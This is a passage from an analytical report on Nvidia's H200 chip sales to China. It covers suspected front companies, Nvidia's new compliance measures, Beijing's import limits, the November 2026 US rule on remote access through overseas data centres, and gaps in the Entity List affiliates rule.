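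Others doubted that he could simply restart it. In *No Red Flags*, an analysis from the chip research firm SemiAnalysis, Nanos, Patel and Sherman (2026) wrote that with Huang back in charge "the status quo is not coming back". They saw suppliers and investors pulling away from anything China-related. They also cited a report by the Korean outlet Chosun Biz that Nvidia had told its manufacturing partners to stop sending AI servers to four Southeast Asian countries. Those shipments are separate from the H200 licences, but the report, if correct, suggests that Nvidia can act quickly when it considers a destination risky.

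The halt is a business decision, and Nvidia could reverse it without seeking new approval for New Matrix, as long as the licence remained valid. Leaving the sales out of the forecast commits Nvidia to little, because the forecast covers only the quarter to the end of January 2027. In the meantime, New Matrix gets no new chips from Nvidia, although a customer that already has some could still send them to be assembled.

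### The board committee

The new body is called the National Security and Export Control Oversight Committee. Nvidia director Suzanne Nora Johnson chairs it, and the other members are fellow directors Stephen Neal and John Dabiri. Nvidia announced that the committee would meet at least quarterly and hire independent experts in law, national security and trade compliance. Nvidia's existing national security and trade compliance teams were to report directly to the committee, and to Kress on daily operations.

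Prickett (2026), in *Nvidia clamps down on export rules*, attributes the committee to questions about Huang's affair and related concerns about export compliance. The timing supports this. In October 2025, The New York Times' *A Mystery C.E.O. and Billions in Sales* reported that the Commerce Department was investigating Megaspeed and questioned how closely Nvidia tracked its chips. The board set up the committee 13 months later, within a week of losing its chief executive.

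The new reporting line may matter more than the meetings. Huang said that Tim Teter, Nvidia's general counsel, was also responsible for checking customers. Bloomberg reported that Teter called Jeffrey Kessler in late summer 2025 to ask whether BIS was involved in Singapore's detention of Alice Huang. Yildirim writes that after the call, BIS staff allegedly faced limits on investigating Megaspeed and had to send all requests for Nvidia through Kessler.

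A company's lawyer can properly call a regulator, and the order of events doesn't show that Teter asked for any restriction. But Teter was both defending Nvidia's interests and overseeing the checks on its customers, and those two jobs can conflict. If compliance staff can go straight to the directors, they can raise doubts that the general counsel or the chief executive would rather not hear.

The committee meets four times a year, so it won't vet each server assembler. But it could have its outside experts re-examine the two dozen or so Chinese companies that Washington has cleared. That would be an inexpensive way to find out whether there are more like New Matrix. There is no report that it has ordered such a review.

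### The programme of 30 November

Nvidia announced the compliance programme the day before Huang's interview in the House. It created the post of chief compliance officer to oversee compliance across the company, including export controls. The post was still empty, and Nvidia said it was considering outside candidates. The chief security officer will now report directly to Huang, as will a new vice president leading a national security team staffed by people with government experience.

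The chief compliance officer will report to both Huang and the board, rather than to a board committee as originally planned, according to *NVIDIA's new chief compliance officer will report directly to Jensen Huang* (Bonifacic, 2026). A compliance chief mainly needs independence to reject customers whom the chief executive wants to keep. Reporting to the board preserves some of that independence, but Huang will presumably have a large say in the officer's pay and prospects.

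The national security team has the job most relevant to New Matrix. It will evaluate the security risks of Nvidia's products, services and customers, according to Yildirim (2026), in *Nvidia Tries to Get Ahead of Jensen Huang’s Week From Hell*. The Times's reporters needed only Chinese company records and a trip to an industrial park to become suspicious, and people with government experience should be able to do at least as much. How much the evaluations would achieve depends on details that Nvidia has left open:

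- If "customers" means only the companies that buy the chips, an assembler like New Matrix could escape review.
- The team may evaluate only new customers, which would leave the companies that Washington has already cleared unexamined.
- An evaluation could consist of a questionnaire that the customer fills in, or it could include a visit. A questionnaire would be much easier for a front company to pass.
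- It is unclear whether the team can stop a sale, or whether Nvidia would pass an unfavourable evaluation to BIS.

Nvidia also said it would "continue" to visit customers' sites after shipment to confirm that its products are still where they are allowed to be, so these visits are not a new safeguard. An inspector who went to New Matrix's registered address would find nobody there, but Nvidia would already have shipped the chips. A visit to the final customer could be more useful if the inspector compared the machines there with the number Nvidia had shipped to the assembler.

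The most technical measure is Fleet Intelligence, a tool that Nvidia introduced in 2025. Customers use it to verify the identity and location of their chips and can show the results to BIS in an audit. Nvidia will require it of "neoclouds" outside the US, meaning companies that rent out computing power on AI chips. The requirement would probably not apply to an assembler like New Matrix, but it might apply to Zhejiang Yindun Cloud Technology if that company rents out computing power.

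Fleet Intelligence covers just over 100,000 data-centre chips so far, a small share of those in use. *Regulations and implications of selling Nvidia's H200 chips*, an analysis on the Effective Altruism Forum, cites a think-tank estimate that Nvidia may have sold around two million H200s in the United States alone. Nanos and colleagues estimate that restricted Nvidia chips drawing more than 1.5 gigawatts of power have ended up in China, which would be at least several hundred thousand chips. The tool also works best with honest customers, because someone who diverted a server could stop reporting its location. Nvidia would then have to treat the missing reports as a reason to investigate.

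Nvidia also said it would apply BIS's new remote access rules worldwide and supported legislation to give them a firmer legal basis. These remaining parts of the programme have little to do with assemblers.

The company also said it trusted lawmakers and officials to set limits on the models and numbers of chips sold to "countries of concern". *Nvidia export compliance push aims to 'protect American technology'* (Stanciuc, 2026) cites Bloomberg's view that the overhaul is a shift from Nvidia's past opposition to tighter controls. It does look like a shift, although Nvidia made the offer when Congress was already close to acting. But limits on models and quantities would not have kept New Matrix out. BIS had allowed the H200 and capped the number of chips for each buyer, and it still cleared New Matrix, an assembler whose office was empty.

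### Critics and supporters

Most of the criticism of Nvidia in these weeks was about Huang. Elizabeth Warren called the board's decision to reinstate him "reckless" and said the company owed Congress answers about its compliance with export controls, Yildirim reports. At the Senate hearing, Republican Katie Britt suggested his mistakes came from arrogance rather than naivety, according to Mollman and Feldman. Neither criticism addressed how Nvidia checks approved Chinese buyers.

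In a Fortune commentary, *Nvidia degrades U.S. national security as Chinese military snags its chips*, Tian (2026) argued more broadly that Nvidia had a record of serious security problems even without Megaspeed, and that official endorsements could not erase it. This argument comes closer to the Times's concern, as does Liza Tobin's complaint about due diligence. Tobin made her complaint before Nvidia announced the committee or the programme, so she was not judging either.

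Jim Himes, a senior Democrat on the House Intelligence Committee, raised a possible link between the scandal and Nvidia's choice of customers. He said the committee would ask Jensen Huang whether Alice Huang had influenced which companies Nvidia sold chips to. There is no public evidence that she had anything to do with New Matrix or Maginfra.

Huang's most powerful supporters were in the White House. Mollman and Feldman report that Huang told the senators Trump had called him twice during his absence, and that Vice President JD Vance had offered to make administration officials available to reassure the board about his return. That support is awkward because the administration also has to police Nvidia's exports. Compliance staff who object to a Chinese customer may have to overrule a chief executive whom the president wanted back.

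## How did the Chinese companies and Beijing respond?

New Matrix did not respond to The New York Times's questions in November, and Maginfra did not respond in September. It is unclear whether China's ministries or state media have commented on either company. Chinese authorities could settle part of the question of whether the companies are fronts, because they hold the identity numbers that the public company registry omits.

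Beijing's limits on H200 imports have had more practical effect than any statement. Nvidia cited the limits when the Times asked about New Matrix. They kept the number of licensed chips in China small for most of 2026, but they predate the article and do not control where a chip goes after it arrives.

### The companies in the investigation

New Matrix did not comment, according to Times of AI's summary of the November article. The summary also names Wise Road, Zhejiang Yindun Cloud Technology and Shanghai Jiatang but includes no reply from them, and it is unclear whether the Times asked them for comment.

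The Times sought comment for its September investigation from Maginfra, Inspur and Aivres, Inspur's former California business. None of them answered, and neither did Alibaba or ByteDance, according to *美國禁令爆大漏洞！中企「換招牌、繞道」拿到輝達AI晶片* (2026), an account of the findings in the Taiwanese newspaper 自由時報.

Maginfra imported over $700 million of servers from Malaysia in six months, 自由時報 reports, and more than 1,500 of them had prices typical of high-end AI equipment. In November 2025 it signed a $165 million contract to sell high-performance computing technology to a unit of a Chinese state-owned bank. These deals make it hard to believe that Maginfra's office was empty because the company hadn't started trading.

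The Malaysian servers can't have come in under the new H200 policy, because case-by-case review covers only shipments from the United States. If they contained restricted Nvidia chips, somebody probably broke US export rules. But it's impossible to tell from prices alone what was inside them, and Maginfra could clear up much of this by naming the models and the customers. William George, head of research at ImportGenius, thought the trade and company records pointed to a Chinese state-backed network for getting around export controls. Maginfra has not publicly responded to his interpretation.

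Some Chinese companies do reply to such questions. Shuoyao, which Bloomberg investigated as part of the Megaspeed affair, had pledged a rack of Blackwell chips in Shanghai as security for a $14 million loan. It described its ties to Megaspeed as "limited to ordinary commercial cooperation", according to Stan (2026), in *Nvidia Blackwell chips pledged for $14M loan at Huang-linked site*. Shuoyao's reply makes a general fear of publicity a slightly less likely explanation for New Matrix's silence. But such a denial is easy to make, and it doesn't explain how chips that Washington bars from China got to Shanghai.

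### Alibaba, Tencent and the military label

The large buyers, Tencent, Alibaba, Baidu and BYD, are known to be real companies, but all four are on the Pentagon list. Their approvals became news when the House committee released the licence records; CNA's *US signed off on sales of nearly 900,000 AI chips to China* (2026) is one example of the coverage.

In January 2025, Tencent called its listing a mistake and denied being a military company or supplier. Alibaba has also denied working for the Chinese military. Both denials came before the records were released, and it is unclear whether any of the four companies has commented on the records.

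A company that truthfully denies supplying the army can still belong on the list, because the law also covers companies that contribute to China's defence industry through "military-civil fusion", Beijing's policy of sharing technology between civilian and military users. A few companies have challenged their listing in American courts. The phone maker Xiaomi sued and was removed from an earlier version of the list in 2021, while the drone maker DJI lost its case in 2025.

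### How Beijing limits H200 imports

Information about the limits comes mostly from news reports and analysts, and their accounts don't fully agree. In January 2026 Beijing approved orders by Alibaba, ByteDance and Tencent for about 400,000 H200s, according to *In taking H200 chips, Beijing balances self-reliance goals with AI growth*, a comment from MERICS, a German think tank that studies China. Smaller companies, which need less computing power, were to use domestic chips from makers such as Huawei and Cambricon.

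Brookings' *Ball game's over*, a June 2026 commentary, instead says that the Chinese authorities had not allowed any purchases, and that Nvidia had sold no H200s to Chinese companies by mid-May. The most likely explanation is that Beijing agreed to the orders in principle and then withheld permission to import the chips, though it could also have changed its mind.

Washington was slow too, granting Nvidia its first H200 licence only in late February. MERICS mentions reports that extra security reviews had delayed exports. By 11 May the US had approved 75,000 Nvidia chips for each of the three companies, or 225,000 in all. Even if Beijing had let everything in, they could have received only a little over half of the 400,000. Brookings's view that Beijing was the obstacle therefore applies better to the spring than to the winter.

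Beijing seems to have eased its restrictions on H200 purchases in the summer. In July it reportedly told Alibaba, ByteDance and the AI developer DeepSeek that it might let them buy some H200s within approved quotas, according to DIGITIMES's *傳中國擬鬆綁NVIDIA H200禁令 將開放AI巨擘採購拯救AI算力荒* (2026). ByteDance and Tencent received the first chips in August under case-by-case import licences, but had to keep most of their US-approved allowances outside the mainland.

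No buyer is known to be exempt from these limits, although the biggest developers of AI models were first in line. In November, people familiar with the approvals told the Times that Baidu, BYD and Tesla's Shanghai business each had US permission for tens of thousands of chips but had not used all of it, Times of AI reports. (BYD's approval stood at only 4,000 in May, so Washington must have raised it if both figures are right.)

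An assembler such as New Matrix presumably needs its customer to have Beijing's permission to import chips, because otherwise it has nothing to put in the servers. If the customer has that permission, New Matrix may handle the chips without Beijing having formed any view of New Matrix itself.

### Why Beijing prefers domestic chips

Brookings gives four reasons, which it infers largely from China's behaviour. The first is that Beijing will accept weaker AI models for now in exchange for a strong chip industry later. Beijing did something similar with payment cards, keeping Visa and Mastercard out of domestic payments from the early 2000s while its own network, China UnionPay, grew. Mastercard got an operating licence only in 2020 and processed its first domestic transaction in 2024, by which time UnionPay could match it.

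Beijing also has good reason to think Washington might cut off the supply, as it did for a few months with the H20. A Chinese company that built its data centres around the H200 could then find itself without chips. Nvidia's unexplained halt in November must have strengthened this worry.

Brookings's third reason is that Chinese companies can work around the shortage. DeepSeek, for instance, optimised its V4 model for Huawei's Ascend chips. Finally, Beijing appears to care more about spreading useful AI through the economy than about having the best model, and cheaper, slightly older models may be enough for that.

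I find the point about supply the most convincing of the four, because it would hold even if Chinese chips stayed inferior. The claim that China doesn't need American chips is weaker. Wei Shaojun, vice chairman of the China Semiconductor Industry Association, has said that importing advanced chips can ease demand pressure, and Wendy Chang, an analyst at MERICS, argues that the top Chinese developers still need Nvidia to keep pace. The soaring price of H200 servers on the mainland's unofficial market also suggests that China needs American chips.

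Domestic chips are improving. The Chinese chipmaker Iluvatar CoreX says its Tiangai 300 beats the H200 on selected metrics, according to DIGITIMES's *China's Nvidia H200 challengers look beyond GPU power* (2026). But this is the company's own benchmark, and buyers also need good software and a way to make thousands of chips work together.

Brookings concluded in June that American companies had no share of China's AI chip market and no prospect of recovering their old position. The claim about market share was out of date within months, once Nvidia's licensed sales to China picked up, though the prediction may still turn out to be right.

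### Do the limits keep H200s from the military?

Nvidia argues that the Chinese military would be foolish to depend on American technology and that Beijing lets in few H200s anyway. Beijing's limits do reduce how many chips could be diverted, since an assembler can't divert chips it never receives.

An import licence from Beijing gives Washington no assurance about military use, because Beijing limits chip imports to protect its chipmakers and avoid dependence on the US, not to keep chips from its own armed forces. If H200s are scarce, officials might well ration them by importance, and defence research could rank high, though there is no public evidence that they have done so.

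自由時報 reports that the Times's September investigation found that Chinese universities, including some that do defence research, had sought or obtained servers that Maginfra and Inspur had built with advanced chips. This matters more than general evidence about Chinese procurement because Washington later counted Maginfra among the approved handlers of H200s. The finding is some evidence of demand, but it does not show diversion to the military, since a university with defence projects also has chemists and linguists who want computing power, and some of the universities may never have received a server.

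Paul Triolo, an analyst whom Brookings cites, sides with Nvidia on the main point, arguing that the Chinese military can now meet its needs with domestic chips. He may be right about the military as a whole, but a laboratory whose code already runs on Nvidia's software could still prefer an H200.

Chips also reach China without passing through the licensing system. In December the Times reported that nearly 400 servers, most with H100 or H200 chips and 28 with Blackwell chips, had ended up at companies connected to Alice Huang, the former Megaspeed executive, and her family (carried by The Straits Times as *Restricted Nvidia chips found at firms in China linked to Alice Huang*, 2026). At eight chips per server, that would be roughly 3,000 chips. The reporters matched serial numbers from filings with China's central bank, which listed the servers as loan collateral, to records on the manufacturers'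 websites.

This finding is part of the Megaspeed affair, and it is better evidence against American controls than against Beijing's limits. Many of the filings date from before December 2025, when neither the H200 policy nor Beijing's 2026 restrictions existed. The filings don't indicate military use. The owners registered the chips with a state body, which suggests that they weren't afraid of Chinese officials learning about them and had to worry mainly about American enforcement.

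Nvidia may not know where the licensed chips went. Tim Teter, its general counsel, told two House committees that he was not sure whether the company had checked on H200s after delivering them to China, according to DIGITIMES's *NVIDIA法務長坦言H200輸中後流向難掌握 是否流入浪潮、新華三仍須確認* (2026). It was still unconfirmed whether any had reached Inspur or H3C.

Inspur and H3C are both connected to the suspicions about the assemblers. Analysts link Maginfra to Inspur, and H3C is a server maker in Tsinghua Unigroup, whose chairman founded Wise Road. Teter's uncertainty doesn't show that either company got any chips, and Nvidia's compliance staff may know more than he did. But if Nvidia hasn't checked, it has little basis for telling the public that diversion is unlikely. Beijing's limits make large diversions of licensed chips harder but have little effect on small ones.

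### Trump and Xi

US Trade Representative Jamieson Greer, cited by Brookings, said chip export controls were not a major topic when Trump met Xi Jinping in May. Trump said after the meeting that China had bought no H200s "because they chose not to" and that it wanted to develop its own chips.

The November talks came less than two weeks after the New Matrix article. Outlook India's *US-China AI Chip War* (2026) reported that, just before the talks, Washington tightened its controls on Chinese companies' use of American chips in overseas data centres. It is unclear whether Trump and Xi discussed the H200 licences. Xi had little reason to ask for more, because Washington had already approved far more chips than Beijing was letting into the mainland. He had more reason to complain about the new restrictions, since Alibaba and ByteDance rely on overseas data centres for computing power they can't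 get at home.

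## What did the November 2026 export rule change?

The November rule restricts renting American AI chips to Chinese companies through data centres abroad. It also requires licences to ship the chips to five countries where BIS sees a high risk of diversion. BIS issued the rule on 16 November 2026, nine days after the Times's article on New Matrix, and it took effect on 19 November. It does not appear to have changed the case-by-case review of H200 sales to China or the screening of approved buyers.

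Officials were working on the rule in August, before the Times raised doubts about New Matrix or Maginfra. Its timing was probably due to the Megaspeed affair.

### Renting chips through a data centre abroad

Before November 2026, a Chinese company needed a licence to buy advanced American chips for use outside China, but generally not to rent them there. Since November 2023 BIS has required a licence to send such chips to any company headquartered in China, wherever the chips are going. In May 2026 it confirmed that the requirement covers Chinese companies' foreign subsidiaries, according to the law firm Crowell's *BIS Confirms Advanced Chip License Requirements Extend to D:5 and Macau-Headquartered Entities* (2026).

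But BIS did not consider renting chips an export. It took that position in a 2009 advisory opinion and reaffirmed it in 2014, as the law firm Wiley explains in *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026). A data-centre company in Malaysia could therefore buy the chips and rent them to a Chinese AI developer.

The November rule narrows this gap by controlling how the chips are used. A supplier now needs a licence if it knows that advanced chips will go into a data centre that provides "significant" computing power to companies with headquarters, or an ultimate parent, in Macau or a country under a US arms embargo, such as China, Russia or Iran. In export law, "knowledge" includes being aware of a high probability, so a supplier can't avoid the licence requirement by ignoring obvious signs.

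"Significant" means more than 12 million units of aggregate total processing performance, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026). The January rule applies the same measure to single chips. An H200 performs about 989 trillion operations per second on 16-bit numbers, so it scores 989 × 16, or roughly 15,800. The 12 million threshold is therefore equivalent to about 760 H200s.

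Suppose a data centre in Japan rents H200 servers to one Chinese company, with eight chips in each server. The first 94 servers stay below the threshold, and the 95th takes the total above it. With Nvidia's newer B200, which has a score of around 36,000, the limit would be about 330 chips.

The threshold is low for AI training. The Chinese developer DeepSeek reported training its V3 model, released in late 2024, on 2,048 H800s, which have about the same processing performance as H200s. That cluster would be about 2.7 times the threshold.

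An operator can't get around the threshold just by spreading the chips over several buildings. Morrison Foerster explains that "linked data centers", which share resources and balance their workloads over a network, count as one. Two linked sites with 400 H200s each for Chinese customers would therefore need a licence, though two unconnected sites under different owners might not. Splitting work between unconnected sites is awkward for training, because the chips have to exchange data constantly, but much easier for running a finished model.

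The requirement still applies after the chips are first sold. If the Japanese data centre bought them for local customers and later signed up a large Chinese one, it would need a licence at that point. The same would apply to a company that bought the chips second-hand. Putting the chips in a foreign-made server doesn't remove the requirement, because the usual exemption for foreign products with a small share of American content does not apply.

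But BIS has not banned these rentals. It will review applications case by case, and it exempts "commercial recommender systems", such as those that online shops and social media companies use. BIS says it exempts them because they pose less of a threat to national security. The exemption could be valuable to ByteDance and Alibaba, which run some of the world's largest recommender systems. It could also be hard to police, since the same chips can rank videos or train a language model.

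The control also probably doesn't cover data centres inside the United States, because it applies to exports and to transfers in foreign countries.

### Licences for five more countries

Exporters now need a licence to send advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil. The Bureau of Industry and Security says these countries have "a higher-than-normal risk of diversion". The commerce secretary can add others after consulting the secretary of state or the president's national security adviser. The 12 million threshold applies only to the data-centre control, so it doesn't exempt small shipments to these countries.

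Chips for companies headquartered in the United States, or with an American ultimate parent, are exempt if the shipments are reported. Stan (2026), in *US curbs China’s remote access to AI chips in overseas data centres*, says the reports are monthly. Morrison Foerster says whoever exports or transfers the chips must file them.

So an American cloud company can equip a data centre in Malaysia without a licence, while a Malaysian competitor needs one. The exemption covers only the five-country requirement, so the American company would still need a licence under the data-centre control if it rented more than 12 million units of computing power to Chinese customers from that site.

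This part of the rule is somewhat relevant to Maginfra, which reportedly imported servers from Malaysia. BIS can now examine a Malaysian buyer before restricted chips reach Malaysia. This would not help BIS vet Maginfra as an assembler of licensed H200s, because those chips have to come from the United States.

### Deadlines to February 2027

BIS issued this as an interim final rule, which takes effect first and invites public comments afterwards. Three dates follow from it:

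- Some shipments already on their way on 19 November had a 30-day grace period, until about 19 December.
- Comments are due by 19 January 2027.
- Data centres that were already providing significant computing power to Chinese companies have 90 days, until 17 February 2027, to get a licence.

The last deadline is tight because a data centre must hold a licence by then, and BIS's time limit for resolving an application is also 90 days. An operator that applied on the first day might not get an answer until the last day. An operator that misses the deadline and continues the service may "face future export restrictions", a vague threat that seems to mean losing access to new American chips.

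### Did it change H200 sales to China?

The Bureau of Industry and Security lists four sets of changes in its summary of the rule. Two are the data-centre control and the five-country requirement. Of the other two, one tightens the checks on foreign factories that make and package advanced chips, and one formally repeals the Biden administration's AI Diffusion Rule, a worldwide licensing system that the government never enforced. None changes the conditions for selling H200s in China, and Morrison Foerster lists no such change either.

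The rule amends ten parts of the export regulations, including all three that the January rule amended, so it may make small edits to the wording around H200s. But a change in who may buy H200s would have mattered a great deal to exporters, and a law firm advising them is very unlikely to have left it out.

The rule mainly targets data centres outside arms-embargoed nations that serve companies from those nations. The summary line of *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad* (Johnson, 2026) could give the opposite impression, because it describes restrictions on sales to data centres "in arms-embargoed nations".

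The control may technically cover a data centre in Hangzhou that rents out licensed H200s, because BIS wrote it to apply to data centres "wherever located". This should make little practical difference, because those chips already needed a licence, BIS reviewed the applications case by case, and the exporter had to list the Chinese customers who would rent the computing power.

To comply with the new control, data centres, foreign chip factories and chip exporters must investigate whether people in China or the other listed countries own or control their customers, directly or indirectly. This is the change closest to better screening, and it looks like the check that was missing for New Matrix, because the January certifications did not require the exporter to state who owned the buyer.

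But the aim is to find out whether a customer is really Chinese, and nobody doubted that New Matrix was. The suspicion was about its owners' links to Wise Road, which is on the Entity List. BIS's summary of the rule doesn't include a new check for such links or a revival of the suspended affiliates rule.

On 20 November, the day after the rule took effect, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said that the US needed no further restrictions on sales of older Nvidia chips to China, according to the Associated Press' *Treasury secretary says no further restrictions are needed for Nvidia chip exports* (2026). This is the best evidence that the administration meant to leave H200 sales alone, because BIS had named his department as an author of the rule. Brian Mast had also published the licence records the day before, singling out New Matrix and Maginfra. However, Bessent was talking about the chips,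 and he could still want BIS to look harder at who receives them.

### Who wrote the rule?

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) normally writes its own rules. The National Security Council and the Treasury Department wrote the November 2026 rule and directed the work, according to BIS's *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026). (The administration's official term for AI is now "super intelligence.") A fellow at the Council on Foreign Relations told The Next Web, "I have never seen a BIS rule that was not written by BIS."

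The press release does not explain the arrangement. BIS will still run the system, and the rule names BIS officials as the contacts for questions.

The most likely explanation is a dispute between Treasury and Commerce. On 11 November Axios reported that Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick had been the main bottleneck for a major national security policy, and that Bessent had challenged him over delays in blocking Nvidia chips from China. The administration disputed the story (Raw Story, *Trump’s cabinet turns on Lutnick for stalling China AI chip crackdown*, 2026). Two days later Bessent publicly criticised Commerce over Megaspeed, adding that people would "have to ask them about their internal processes" (Lotz, *Bessent puts Megaspeed heat on Lutnick*, 2026).

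At about the same time, two people familiar with the process said Commerce was finalising the rule. The Information's *Commerce Department Finalizing Long-Awaited AI Remote Access Rule* suggested that this could help the department answer its critics. If so, it was odd that BIS credited other departments a few days later.

Treasury and the National Security Council may have taken over a stalled draft and insisted on taking credit for it. Or Commerce may have wanted to avoid being associated with a rule likely to annoy Nvidia, Beijing and several governments in Southeast Asia. The first explanation fits the Axios story better, but neither has been confirmed.

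### What prompted it?

Plans for a rule on remote access predate both of the Times's articles. The Information's *Trump Administration Working on AI Rule to Curb China’s Remote Access* had appeared by 28 August, and the House had passed a bill on the same subject, the Remote Access Security Act, in January (Wise, 2026, *House Passes Remote Access Security Act to Limit Adversaries’ Remote Access*). Bloomberg reported in July 2025 that Commerce had drafted chip restrictions for Malaysia and Thailand, which are both on the five-country list.

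The timing suggests that the rule was a response to the Megaspeed affair. BIS issued it four days after Jensen Huang resigned, and Dille called it the first policy response to the scandal. Megaspeed's business also closely resembled what the rule restricts. The company provides computing power to Chinese customers from data centres in Southeast Asia, including Malaysia, according to ABC News' *Trump administration moves to block China from indirect access* (2026), an Associated Press story.

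On 16 November, the day BIS filed the rule for publication, the Commerce and Justice departments issued a joint statement defending their record on Megaspeed. They said Nvidia had put the company on its "no sell" list in June 2025, and that Commerce agents had inspected its sites with the Singapore police that month. President Trump also left on 16 November for a trip on which he expected to meet Xi Jinping. The administration might normally have waited until after such a meeting to issue a rule that would annoy Beijing, so pressure at home was probably strong, though Trump may also have wanted something to bargain with.

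There is much less reason to think that the New Matrix article prompted the rule. Nine days would have been very little time to write amendments to ten parts of the regulations, and none of the main changes deals with server assemblers in China. The Times's September reporting is slightly more likely to have prompted it. It described Inspur's former California business sending servers to China through Southeast Asia, the kind of trade that the five-country requirement could expose. The reporting may have helped the case for a rule that officials were already preparing, but no official is reported to have cited it.

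### What could it cost?

The cost depends on how much computing power Chinese companies rent abroad and how many licences BIS grants. Neither is known, but the cases already in the news give a rough sense of scale.

The Information linked at least $7.5 billion of Nvidia chips to the Megaspeed affair. Losing $7.5 billion in sales would equal about 15% of the roughly $51 billion that Nvidia's data-centre business took in during the quarter to October 2025, and Nvidia presumably made those sales over a much longer period. It had also stopped selling to Megaspeed 17 months before the rule, so it had already lost that business.

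Nvidia can probably sell many of the affected chips to other buyers as long as demand exceeds supply. The cost to Nvidia would rise if BIS refused most licences while Chinese companies made up a large part of the demand in Southeast Asia.

Cloud companies have more to lose, because they have already paid for the buildings and chips. Without a licence, an operator that rents 10,000 H200s to Chinese companies would have to withdraw about 9,240 of them from those customers by 17 February. If it charged $2 per chip per hour and rented them out all year, about $160 million in annual revenue would be at risk. The loss would be smaller if other customers rented the chips.

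Operators also face compliance costs. Morrison Foerster suggests that those with several sites consider separating the computing power they provide to Chinese customers from the rest. Separating it could leave some chips idle while others are overbooked.

### Objections and replies

Morrison Foerster's main legal complaint is that BIS made "significant but contestable assertions" about the legal status of earlier data centres that served Chinese companies remotely. Operators who relied on the opinions of 2009 and 2014 could reasonably feel that BIS changed its position after they had spent the money. BIS calls the new control a "logical extension" of existing ones, because Chinese companies already needed a licence to obtain the chips. That is a decent argument for the policy but a weaker one for treating old contracts as suspect.

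The firm also advises companies to comment on the threshold and on how BIS counts chips across linked sites, both of which could change after January. A higher threshold would spare small operators, but DeepSeek trained its V3 model on only 2,048 chips, less than three times the current limit.

Governments in the five countries may object to being singled out, especially since American companies can build there without a licence. The AI Diffusion Rule ended in 2025 amid protests from industry and US partners. The administration can reply that its rule names five countries instead of covering the whole world, and that chips have leaked through the region. It has also threatened to impose import restrictions and further licence requirements on countries that tolerate evasion.

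Members of Congress more often complain that controls are too weak. But in the House Select Committee on the CCP's *Commerce Rule Closes Loophole China Was Exploiting* (2026), John Moolenaar, the committee's Republican chair, called the rule "an important step" and said that America's "most advanced AI chips are simply not for sale" to China. The US does allow sales of the H200 to China. That chip is powerful enough that BIS requires a licence when a data centre in Japan rents 760 of them to a Chinese company. By May, the US had approved up to 75,000 for a single buyer inside China, almost 100 times as many.

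## Would existing or proposed checks catch a front company?

Simple checks would probably have worked best on New Matrix, such as visiting its address and looking up its owners in Chinese company records, as the Times's reporters did. The suspended affiliates rule would probably have missed both New Matrix and Maginfra, because it counts shares held by parties on the Entity List, and nobody has reported that a listed party holds shares in either company. Nvidia's location software could show that licensed H200s were in China, but they are allowed to be there.

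| Check | New Matrix | Maginfra | How a front could pass |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Affiliates rule (suspended) | Probably passes | Probably passes | Keep listed parties' shares below 50%, or hide them |
| Visit before approval | Fails, unless it has premises elsewhere | Fails at its registered office, but may have a real warehouse | Prepare for an announced visit |
| Disclosure of ultimate owners | Officials would see the two owners' names | Depends on who its shareholders are | Name people who hold shares for someone else |
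| Visit after shipment | Could reveal missing servers | Could reveal missing servers | Have the customer choose which machines to show |
| Location software | Passes if the chips stay in China | Passes if the chips stay in China | Keep the chips in China, or rent them out remotely |

### The affiliates rule and the trade truce

Until September 2025, the Entity List covered a listed company and its branches but not its legally separate subsidiaries. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) worried that listed companies could create new subsidiaries, which BIS would then have to find and list one at a time. BIS's *Expansion of End-User Controls to Cover Affiliates of Certain Listed Entities* (2025) automatically extended the restrictions to any foreign company at least half owned, directly or indirectly, by listed parties. BIS took the 50% threshold from the Treasury Department's financial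 sanctions.

The rule was in force for about six weeks. BIS suspended it for a year from 10 November 2025, during a trade truce with China. Trump announced the H200 policy a month later, so the rule has never applied to an H200 licence.

Under the Bureau of Industry and Security's *One Year Suspension of Expansion of End-User Controls for Affiliates* (2025), the rule would have returned automatically on 10 November 2026. The bureau's *Extension of the Suspension of Expansion of End-User Controls for Affiliates* (2026) extended the suspension to 10 January 2027. It was filed on 5 November, two days before the Times published its New Matrix article, so it was not a response to the article.

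The notice gives no reason for the extension, but DIGITIMES's *US-China trade truce gains breathing room* (2026) links it to the truce. China's commerce ministry made a matching concession on 9 November, extending its suspension of export controls on 16 American entities by two months and crediting the latest round of trade talks, according to Xinhua's *China extends suspension of export controls on 16 U.S. entities* (2026). The affiliates rule will return in January unless BIS extends its suspension again.

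### How the 50% test adds up

In a two-layer example from BIS, Companies A and B are both on the Entity List. A owns 35% of Company C and B owns 15%, so together they own half of C, and C is restricted. C owns half of Company D, so D is restricted too.

The rule does not multiply the stakes. A and B have an effective interest of only 25% in D (half of a half), but once C is restricted, its whole stake in D counts. The same method can produce odd results if A sells a single percentage point of C:

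| | A and B's share of C | C's share of D | A and B's effective share of D | Is D restricted? |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| BIS's example | 50% | 50% | 25% | Yes |
| A sells one point, and C owns all of D | 49% | 100% | 49% | No |

In the second case the listed companies have almost twice as large an interest in D, and D is free to buy.

New Matrix could probably pass an ownership check more simply. If its owners were two people, holding 60% and 40%, who were also directors of a company that Wise Road owns outright, Wise Road's share of New Matrix would still be zero, because a director's personal shares don't belong to the fund. If the 60% owner were instead a company at least half owned by Wise Road, New Matrix would be restricted.

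An ownership test like this is especially poorly suited to private equity. The firm that manages a fund often puts in only about 1% of the money, and outside investors supply the rest. A fund run by Wise Road could therefore control New Matrix even if Wise Road itself owned very little of it. The test would not catch New Matrix unless BIS had listed the fund or its investors.

The reported case against Maginfra is that it shares patents and personnel with Inspur, neither of which counts as ownership. Reported stakes can also fall sharply. An Inspur company described Aivres, Inspur's former California business, as wholly owned in August 2023, but by November 2025 The Wall Street Journal was reporting an Inspur stake of 33%, according to Asia Times. If Inspur held 33% of Maginfra, the rule would restrict Maginfra only if other listed parties held at least another 17%.

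### What the rule would add anyway

The affiliates rule would still have given Nvidia a good reason to investigate New Matrix's owners. *A Watershed Moment for Export Controls*, by the law firm Gibson Dunn, points out that exporters are strictly liable under the rule. They can therefore break it without knowing who owns their customer. An exporter that knows a listed party has a stake but can't work out its size would have to determine the size or apply for a licence. The application would have to name the listed owners and explain what the exporter had done to find out how much they own.

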